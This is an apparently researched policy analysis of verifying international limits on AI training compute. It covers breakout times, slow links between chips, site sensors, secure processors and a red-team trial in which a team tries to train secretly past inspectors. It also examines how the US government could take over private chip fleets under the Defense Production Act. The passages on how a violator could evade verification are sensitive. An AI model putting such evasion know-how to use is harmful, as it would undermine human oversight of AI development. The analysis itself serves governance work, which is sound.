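These procedures are mainly for undeclared sites. At a declared serving site, inspectors would already be in the building and might notice a change within hours, but noticing it would not stop the run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, in which a government expels the inspectors and starts training. For those cases, they rely on sanctions, sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

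### Why passing the cap is not yet a breakout

A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be weaker than many that people already use. The drafters set the cap well below the level they consider dangerous so that a violator who passed it would still need more computation to reach that level. How long that takes depends on how many chips the violator has and how large the dangerous run is.

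| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap) | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e | 42 minutes | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 1.8 million (chips inside China, early 2026) | 23 minutes | 8 days | 80 days | 2.2 years |
| 6 million (about OpenAI's fleet, end of 2026) | 7 minutes | 2.4 days | 24 days | 8 months |
| 30 million (about all US chips, September 2026) | 83 seconds | 12 hours | 5 days | 7 weeks |

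The trend implies that the largest run at the end of 2026 will be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 5 × 10²⁸ is ten times that. The times cover only the run itself and assume 40% utilization. The larger fleets would take longer than these times because their chips are spread over many sites.

If the dangerous run is ten times larger than any so far, a country with a million chips would need four years, and other governments would have plenty of time to respond. If it is no larger than the biggest runs of 2026, the United States could finish within weeks of deciding to start, including the time to switch. China's run times in the table are about 17 times as long as those of the United States, so China would depend much more on early detection. This imbalance could make the agreement hard to negotiate.

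Research can shorten these times without new chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run that would take 145 days now would take 16 days in two years. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, including methods for training across scattered sites. A violator might need new research to get from a larger model to a dangerous one, which would lengthen the breakout, but existing models could do some of that research.

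### Ways to keep serving chips from training

An agreement that allows serving needs a way to show that the chips are doing nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long various verification methods would take to prepare. The methods also differ in what protection remains if a government expels the inspectors.

| Method | What it establishes | Estimated preparation | After an expulsion |
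|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups cannot pre-train a large model together | Under 1 year | The owner must restore the links |
| Re-running samples of declared work | The declared work really took place | 1–5 years | No protection |
| Comparing power and network readings with an approved baseline | The chips are doing the approved kind of work | Under 2 years | No protection |
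| Secure processors beside the chips | What each chip ran, or that it ran only permitted work | 2–5 years | Chips can stop when their licenses expire |
| Chips that can only serve | The chips are very inefficient for training | 1–4 years | Still inefficient |
| Cutting the power | The chips are doing nothing | Under 1 year | The owner must restore power |

Two of these methods could have been ready by now if someone had built them. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips since a 2024 report, and they thought the work would take two to five more years.

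### Slow links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart calculated how much more communication is needed for training than for serving Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. In their example, the chips are H100s in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups.

During training, each group sends a full set of updates every 6.2 seconds. At 2 bytes per weight, this comes to 131 gigabytes per second. During serving, the group reads up to 40,000 tokens a second, and each token takes at most 17 bits to send:

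**40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second**

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. To allow for low-communication training, Scher and Thiergart assumed that groups could exchange updates a hundredth as often and shrink each update to a hundredth of its size. Training would then need 13 megabytes per second. They suggested a limit of 1 megabit (0.125 megabytes) per second, which is enough for serving but only about a hundredth of what this training needs.

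Inspectors could confirm the limit by examining cables and switches and leaving cameras in place. They would not need to see the model, its code or users' conversations, which makes the method unusually attractive to governments that distrust each other.

However, the limit makes serving harder. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama's weights would take 75 days, so operators would need occasional supervised access to fast links. Images and video need more bandwidth than text. Operators could no longer process prompts on one rack and write answers on another, because moving the stored results for a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take 22 hours.

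The limit is also too low for newer hardware. In Epoch AI's model of an ideal rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the rack reads about 5 million tokens a second when it serves 800 users with short requests. At 17 bits per token, this is about 85 megabits per second. Real racks are slower and text compresses well, but negotiators would probably have to allow more than 1 megabit per second. Even a limit of 100 megabits per second would be far below the roughly 17,000 that Streaming DiLoCo needs for a model with a trillion weights. Limits on communication may restrain reinforcement learning less than pre-training.

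Slow links could also lengthen an open breakout. Rewiring a large data center might take about three months, compared with a day or two for a rehearsed changeover. The added delay would be much shorter if operators kept the fast network switches in the building for loading models, so the agreement should require them to store the switches elsewhere between uses.

### Monitoring at the site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use separate devices at the site, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

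The site devices check the operator's account of its work. Network taps record random samples of the data that passes between chips, and analysts compare the samples with what the declared work should produce. Other sensors measure quantities such as power use and temperature. Inspectors can use these readings to estimate how much computation the site performed and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it.

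Inspectors can also re-run samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If they get the same results, the work took place as described. The same prompt can give slightly different results on different runs, so engineers first have to make serving repeatable enough to check. Establishing a trusted cluster is also difficult, because each government has to believe that its secrets will not leak from it.

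This kind of accounting works better for high caps than for low ones. One million H100e could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is only 0.008% of that. No realistic set of meters could account for a fleet's work that precisely. Baker and colleagues were considering larger violations, in which thousands of chips run for several months and use at least ten times the MIRI cap. Slow links avoid this problem because inspectors don't need to account for every operation on chips that cannot join a large run.

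A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), aims to make site checks less intrusive by placing the check at the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world instead of on each chip or server. The check is meant to help confirm that the operator has declared all its work and described it correctly. Deciding whether that work is allowed is a separate task.

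For serving, that task includes checking what the models do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running automatic classifiers on all prompts, tool use and answers to find forbidden AI research. This would require far more access to private data than a check on training would. Research can also use relatively few chips, so the check gives strong assurance only if it covers almost every relevant cluster. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a narrower approach, in which inspectors audit the jobs that use the most compute and track how much capacity a company uses for its own AI agents.

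Another option is to require AI companies to use their compute to serve outside customers. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the US government could require this for all of their compute as a temporary pause. A longer-lasting version would require it for at least perhaps 70%. Auditors with the access of a senior employee would check that the customers were real and that the company was not training on their data. The 70% rule would slow development but would not enforce a cap on training. If OpenAI had six million H100e, the other 30% would be 1.8 million, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 minutes.

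Baker and colleagues conclude that determined states could probably get around both the built-in checks and the site devices until these have had much more development and testing. Checks that rely on people are ready now, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology, which is why the MIRI draft starts with on-site inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites this way, with more than 1,400 cameras around the world.

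### Checks built into chips or beside them

A chip with the right security features could sign a record of the code, data and model it used. Inspectors would then have direct evidence of the chip's work instead of inferring it from power readings. Several chip designers already offer some of these features to protect customers' data, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried them with Anthropic in a small test of confidential model evaluations.

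The difficulty is making the features secure enough for rival governments. Chip designers have usually put speed ahead of security, and manufacturers cannot fix some flaws after a chip is made, so operators may have to replace the flawed chips. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each costs $120 billion. The United States alone now has several times the computing capacity of 4 million H100s.

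A separate secure processor in a sealed box with the AI chip would avoid some of that cost. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rival states could come to trust such a device. The states could design it together, or each could supply its own processor and have the box shut down if the two processors gave different results. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second processor might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. International staff would also watch production and take apart a random sample of finished devices.

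These devices could restrain an open breakout, which ordinary monitoring can't do. If each chip needed a new license every few weeks, a government's chips would soon stop working after it expelled the inspectors. But whoever controls the licenses could use them to shut down a rival's economy, so Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Fewer chips

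The most dependable way to lengthen a run is to leave fewer chips to perform it. To keep a country a year away from completing a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the Iran agreement kept Iran a year from a bomb, the agreement could allow it no more than

**5 × 10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000) ≈ 400,000 H100e**

That is about 1% of the chips running in the world at the end of 2026. If a dangerous model takes ten times as much training, each country could keep 4 million chips. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor of three each year, the permitted number would fall by the same factor.

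Governments could reach such numbers by limiting new production, as the MIRI draft allows, and letting old chips wear out over a few years. They could replace general-purpose chips with chips that can only serve models, though existing inference chips can usually still train them. They could also switch chips off and seal them. This can be done and undone quickly, so it helps detect a breakout more than it delays one. Finally, they could destroy chips, the only one of these steps that an owner cannot reverse.

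Destroying chips without closing the factories would gain little time, however. Suppliers delivered about 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, and at that rate they could replace a fleet of one million H100e in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed.

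### Watching the chips or removing them

Supporters of monitored serving argue first that a shutdown would be expensive. Closing OpenAI's and Anthropic's services for a year would lose about $117 billion in sales at late-2026 rates. Governments are also more likely to sign an agreement that lets them keep their chips. Scher and colleagues did not think the longer breakout time clearly justified destroying the chips, since they expect inspectors to be able to track chips and check their use.

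In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) support part of this view. They compared eight proposed agreements and judged that inspectors could control declared sites, with a complete power cut as the fallback. They think hidden chips are the weak point. Epoch AI had located sites with only about 15% of the world's AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and had traced more than three-quarters of all chips to an owner. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right, closing the serving sites would remove the chips that inspectors can watch most easily and leave the hidden ones.

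That analysis covers only technical feasibility, but the strongest case for removing chips is political. Inspectors can cut the power only while the host government lets them. A country that left the agreement would have its chips, buildings and electricity ready, and the other parties might have only weeks to choose between accepting a dangerous model and attacking its data centers. The draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters, but a country racing to build superintelligence would have strong reasons to ignore those requirements.

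Another reason to remove chips is that existing models may already be able to do much of the work of AI research. If they can, running them on a serving fleet could shorten a future breakout without violating any limit on training. To detect this, inspectors would have to read and judge what the models were doing, which is harder than checking for a training run and may become harder as the models improve.

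Monitoring therefore seems adequate against secret training at declared sites, if slow links back it up. It does not by itself protect against a government that breaks the agreement openly. Protecting against an open breach requires either a permitted fleet small enough that other countries could respond in time, or chips that cannot train without the other parties' consent. Scher and colleagues mention further options, such as shutdown switches that the United States and China could each use on the other's chips, or placing important data centers in third countries that could seize them.

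### A trial of monitored serving

A joint trial could show whether monitored serving is safe enough to allow. The United States and China could each offer a site that serves real customers with about 10,000 H100e. Engineers would install slow links, sensors and cameras, and the sites would operate normally for three months. Each site would cost about $40 million at 2026 rental prices, and its customers would pay much of that.

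A team with full control of the site's software would try to train a model there at times the inspectors did not know in advance. The organizers would record how much training the team completed before the inspectors noticed, how often the inspectors raised false alarms, and how much the service slowed down. At full speed, 10,000 H100e need almost three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors at a site of this size would have a fair chance of catching the run before it passed the cap.

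For a large fleet, the most important result would be the training speed the team achieved. If the slow links held training to 1% of normal speed, a million H100e would take about three days to pass the cap and 40 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 30% of normal speed, the larger run would take 16 months, and governments would have to rely on reducing the number of chips.

The trial should end with an open breakout, in which the organizers send the inspectors away, order the owner to restore full training capacity as quickly as possible, and time the work. Officials from both countries should also practice deciding how to respond, starting from the first alarm. If restoring the site took three months and the governments could agree on action in one, they could reasonably allow serving on a fleet of that design. If restoring it took two days, they would have to set the number of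 permitted chips based only on how long a training run would take.

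## A government taking over private fleets

A government that wanted a very large training run, whether to break an international limit or to win a race where no limit exists, would first need control of the chips. In the United States, private companies own and operate nearly all of them. The government's main legal tool for taking control is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Act gives the government a strong claim to computing time that companies already sell, but a much weaker one to the companies' staff, methods and models, which a large training run also needs.

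### What the Act allows

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Defense Production Act has three parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII includes voluntary agreements with industry and a pool of executives who volunteer to serve the government in an emergency.

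The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The president therefore cannot use the Act to confiscate chips.

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) divides Title I of the act into two powers. The first is the priority order, which moves the government to the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Agencies use these orders regularly, including for software. Under the second, stronger power, the president can make a company accept a contract and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defense requires. This wording seems broad enough to cover data centers as facilities and computing time as a service.

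The government used its allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise barely used that power since the 1950s, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

Lawyers see several limits. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The chip shortage of 2026 would make that easier to argue. It is less clear whether a company has to supply something it does not normally make. Some federal agencies think it does, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly. The current regulation lets a company refuse an order for a service it does not perform, unless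 the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical when the executive branch uses ambiguous laws to claim vast economic powers.

### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted those limits removed and gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree.

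Rozenshtein separates two demands the government could have made of Anthropic. The first was a request for the same model without the contract's restrictions. The government would call that an existing product on new terms, while Anthropic would answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favors the government here. The second was an order to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals. That looks much more like a new product, and the order might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

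The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under other laws. A federal appeals court upheld one designation in September and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, while a court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

An order for chips would probably have a stronger legal basis than either demand if the government sent it to a cloud company. Cloud companies already rent out chips, so the government would be asking for an existing product and for priority over other customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could thus take much of a developer's fleet without giving the developer an order.

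OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models. If the government ordered one of them to carry out a training run that the government had designed, the company could argue that it offers no such service. It would probably comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. But a threat can also get companies to comply without a court ruling. By late February other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work.

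### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A clause in a temporary spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, moved the date to December 11. The bill became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The government has kept using the Act, and on October 8 the Energy Department (2026) announced plans to spend up to $150 million under Title III on oil refineries.

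Whether the Defense Production Act would get a longer renewal was still undecided in early December. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on December 7 that negotiators had no deal on the next spending bill, which could carry another extension. The Act has lapsed twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A few sections never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One of them protects companies from damages when they break other contracts to obey an order, but the power to issue such orders does expire.

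Congress has competing proposals for extending the Act. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) would extend it unchanged to September 2031. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that has the same end date but would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would be only a modest obstacle to a takeover, because the president declares national emergencies.

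### What the government would have to pay

Under a priority order, the government is a paying customer. If the United States had 72% of the world's 33 to 42 million H100e at the end of 2026, about 27 million were running there. Renting them all for 100 days would cost $110 billion to $149 billion at $1.70 to $2.30 per H100e-hour, roughly what large customers pay. The fund that pays for Title III is allowed to carry over only $750 million from year to year, enough to rent them all for 12 to 16 hours.

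If the government takes control without a contract, the Constitution requires it to pay "just compensation" for the property it takes. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the Army owed a laundry more than rent for using its plant in wartime, because the owner had also lost customers. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), it held that the government owed nothing to gold mines it had ordered to close, because it had not taken them over. An AI company might therefore get generous compensation if officials occupied its data centers, but none if they only ordered it to stop serving users.

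The fleet's customers would probably get no compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), a buyer lost a valuable steel contract when the government took the mill's whole output, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government didn't owe the buyer compensation.

### Four degrees of takeover

A government can take over a fleet to different degrees. The run sizes in the table are calculated for 100-day runs in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. They are upper limits because they include every available chip in one run.

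| Degree | Share of US chips | Largest run, FLOP | What the state would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying capacity | 2–3% | 2–3 × 10²⁷ | Training staff, software, a strong model to start from |
| Priority over other cloud customers | Up to two-thirds | 6 × 10²⁸ | The same, and the goodwill of the developers it displaces |
| Directing one company's run | 20–26% for OpenAI | 2 × 10²⁸ | Willing cooperation, a settled legal basis |
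| Pooling rivals' chips | Nearly all | 9 × 10²⁸ | Common software, a single team, a settled legal basis |

The government could **buy capacity** without special powers, but little is available on the market. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute for a single quarter, and that sum would rent roughly 600,000 to 800,000 H100e for the quarter at late-2026 prices. The government might find about as much, although its purchases would push prices up.

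**Priority access** to cloud capacity covers much more compute. At the end of 2025, about 11.5 million H100e were running in the United States. Google's own divisions, Meta and SpaceXAI used about 4 million of these, so cloud companies could have been renting out at most two-thirds of the total. Priority access to a developer's models would give the government answers ahead of other users, but no training compute.

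The government could also claim new chips before anyone installs them. At the 2026 pace, three months of American deliveries come to more than 5 million H100e, nearly as many as OpenAI's whole fleet. Taking them would not interrupt any existing service, but it would be slower than taking over a running fleet because new chips take months to install. The government would also have to claim the buildings and power meant for them.

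**Directing one company's training run** gives the government fewer chips than the widest use of priority orders, but the chips come with engineers, tested software and a current model. The government would depend on people who may not want to help, and it could not easily tell whether technical trouble or quiet resistance was slowing the run.

**Pooling rivals' chips** would require the government to use its allocation power to the limit or obtain a new law. The easiest approach would be to give the chips to one willing developer, which would supply its own staff and model. But the pool would include chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and the developer with the best documented ability to use all three is Anthropic, which the Pentagon has been fighting in court.

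### Staff and cooperation

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading laboratory, thinks the government could get the chips but would damage what makes them useful. Existing computing capacity could change hands within weeks, if the laboratory receiving it could make it work. Knowledge is harder to transfer, since much of it is in the heads of a few researchers and was never written down. Many of them are rich enough to quit.

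The blogger imagines a government that first obtains a company's existing model, then its newest one, and finally forces the company to retrain it without its refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and write more defensive memos. Three or four key researchers leave within a month. Investors become nervous, and the company can no longer afford the chips it has promised to buy. The government then rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer among the best.

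This scenario is hypothetical, and each step assumes that the previous one went badly. But Meta's experience gives some support to the point about teams. The company hired leading researchers with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, yet it had not regained a place among the top laboratories by early 2026, and more chips would probably not have changed that.

The decline in jhallard's story also takes many months, while a single run on a rehearsed recipe might take four. A government that wanted one large model quickly could get it before most of the damage occurred. It would struggle much more to produce the next model, and many researchers would probably guess this when deciding whether to stay.

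### Pooled compute in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, is the best-known detailed scenario about pooling. They present it as a best guess at how events might go. The leading American company in it is the fictional OpenBrain.

In the scenario, China is the first to pool its compute. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute and is six months behind. Its leader nationalizes AI research, and companies begin to share methods, data and chips under one leading firm. This collective soon uses almost half of the country's compute, and over 80% of new chips go to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The scenario's summary gives that site 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American laboratory has. That does not quite match the main text, since half of China's 12% would be only 6%, but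 the summary may refer to a later date.

The United States waits longer, until late 2027. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, the president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, a 2.5-fold gain. Berg and Ho expected a four- to fivefold gain from merging American compute. The scenario's gain is smaller mainly because OpenBrain starts with a larger share.

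The forecast behind these numbers has held up well so far. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the world to have 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, and suppliers had delivered about 42 million by September. Dean also expected the leading company to have 14% of the world's compute around that time, and OpenAI probably had about 16%. These figures don't confirm the scenario's political assumptions that governments act quickly and companies obey.

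Under Dean's forecast, a government that took over the leading company would also use the pooled compute mostly to speed up research. By the last quarter of 2027, the company spends 35% of its compute on research experiments, 22% on generating data and 20% on training runs. Pre-training accounts for only 1 of those 20 percentage points. Only 13% of the compute, about 2 million H100e, serves outside customers, so the government would find few serving chips to divert. Research would also make the pool easier to use, since most experiments do not need millions of chips to work in step.

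### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner argued for a single project mainly on grounds of security and command. The case against it is that several competing companies may learn faster than one. They bet on different methods, and a good result at one shows the others what to copy. OpenAI, for example, bet early on reasoning models. If the managers of a single project had rejected that idea, they might have taken years to discover the mistake. Rivals also help each other directly. According to jhallard, xAI's engineers wrote software with Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic cut them off.

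Rough arithmetic shows how the two effects compare. Suppose pooling gives the project 4.5 times the compute of the leading company. The lead then shrinks for two reasons. The leading company would have grown about fourfold a year on its own, while the national total grows about 2.5-fold, so the ratio falls by a factor of 1.6 each year. The project may also find better methods more slowly. Such methods have been cutting the computation a given ability needs by a factor of three a year. If bad management removes a share *s* of that progress,

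**years until the lead is gone = ln 4.5 ÷ (ln 1.6 + s × ln 3)**

A perfectly managed project would keep its lead for 3.2 years. One that lost half its progress in methods would keep it for 1.5 years, and one that found no new methods would keep it for just under a year.

On these assumptions, even a badly run project would come out ahead in a race that ended within a year, but a well-run one would gain little in a race that lasted five years. The figures somewhat overstate the project's advantage, because they assume that all the pooled chips are useful from the first day. An outsider would probably need three to six months to gain control of them and get them running well.

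A government could keep some of the benefits of competition by pooling the chips but not the researchers. Two or three teams could propose large runs, and the project would give its chips to the best proposal. The Manhattan Project did something similar when it developed several methods of enriching uranium at once. Rival companies might not be willing to show each other their proposals, however.

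### China's position

China has far fewer chips. If Beijing had taken over all 1.8 million H100e inside the country in early 2026, it would have had about as many as OpenAI alone was using. Another million or so were in foreign data centers, where Beijing has no authority to seize them.

China's government can probably instruct companies more directly, with less risk of a court challenge. That would reduce legal delays, but it would not make Huawei's chips work smoothly with Nvidia's or move scattered chips to one site. Even AI 2027 allows about a year to bring the best Chinese researchers together.

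Control over new chips may matter more. If China's stock grew 2.25-fold a year, as Dean expected the world's to, sending 80% of new chips to one site would collect about 1.8 million H100e there within a year, as many as the whole country had at the start. This would take no chips from existing users and would avoid most of the difficulty of training across distant sites. Export controls make such growth doubtful, but a state with few chips gains more from choosing where to put them than from seizing those already in use.

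### Customers, public services and rivals

A complete takeover would leave businesses and public services with no other large provider to switch to. It would also hurt the government, since the Pentagon uses commercial models, and the training project, whose engineers use the same models to write software.

For these reasons a government would probably keep part of the fleet serving. It could protect hospitals, emergency services and defense work, while everyone else waits longer or uses smaller models. The Act would allow such rationing if courts read its allocation power broadly. A government could also use rationing to limit an AI developer's computing rather than expand it. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a scenario posted on a forum, a president responds to a chip shortage by limiting OpenBrain's share so that other essential work can continue.

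Legal time limits would hardly restrain a single training run. An amendment posted on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) would cap control over the civilian market at one year, with a possible 180-day extension. A 100-day run would take less than a third of the initial year.

Rivals would almost certainly notice a large takeover. Users around the world would lose service within hours, companies would go to court, and thousands of employees would know. A claim on new chips would be harder to notice, although buyers whose orders didn't arrive would ask why. Foreign governments would then have months to respond before the training run finished. In AI 2027, Chinese officials who fear falling behind discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A government that pools chips to gain a lead could therefore provoke an attack on its own supply of new chips.

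### Signs that a takeover had become practicable

The clearest legal sign would be a court decision upholding an allocation order for computing time. A long renewal of the Act would matter less, because it would leave the dispute about its limits unresolved. A Commerce Department rule for assigning AI chips in an emergency would show that officials had at least worked out whom to order and what to ask for.

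Contracts signed in advance would be stronger evidence than any of these. American airlines already promise aircraft to the military in emergencies through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. A similar agreement with cloud companies could specify the sites, the price and the notice period, which would remove most of the legal delay. Congress would also have to provide enough money. The Pentagon requested about $30 billion for all its fiscal 2027 work under the Act, enough to rent every American AI chip for three to four weeks.

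A government would find it harder to organize the people than the chips. Outsiders could look for engineers with security clearances at several developers, and for an agreement on which company's software and model the project would start from. The most convincing sign of readiness would be a rehearsal in which one company's engineers took over a rival's site and trained on it at normal speed. If they reached that speed in two weeks, a government could count on much of the national fleet in a crisis, but if they were still fixing faults after three months, it would do better to claim newly made chips.
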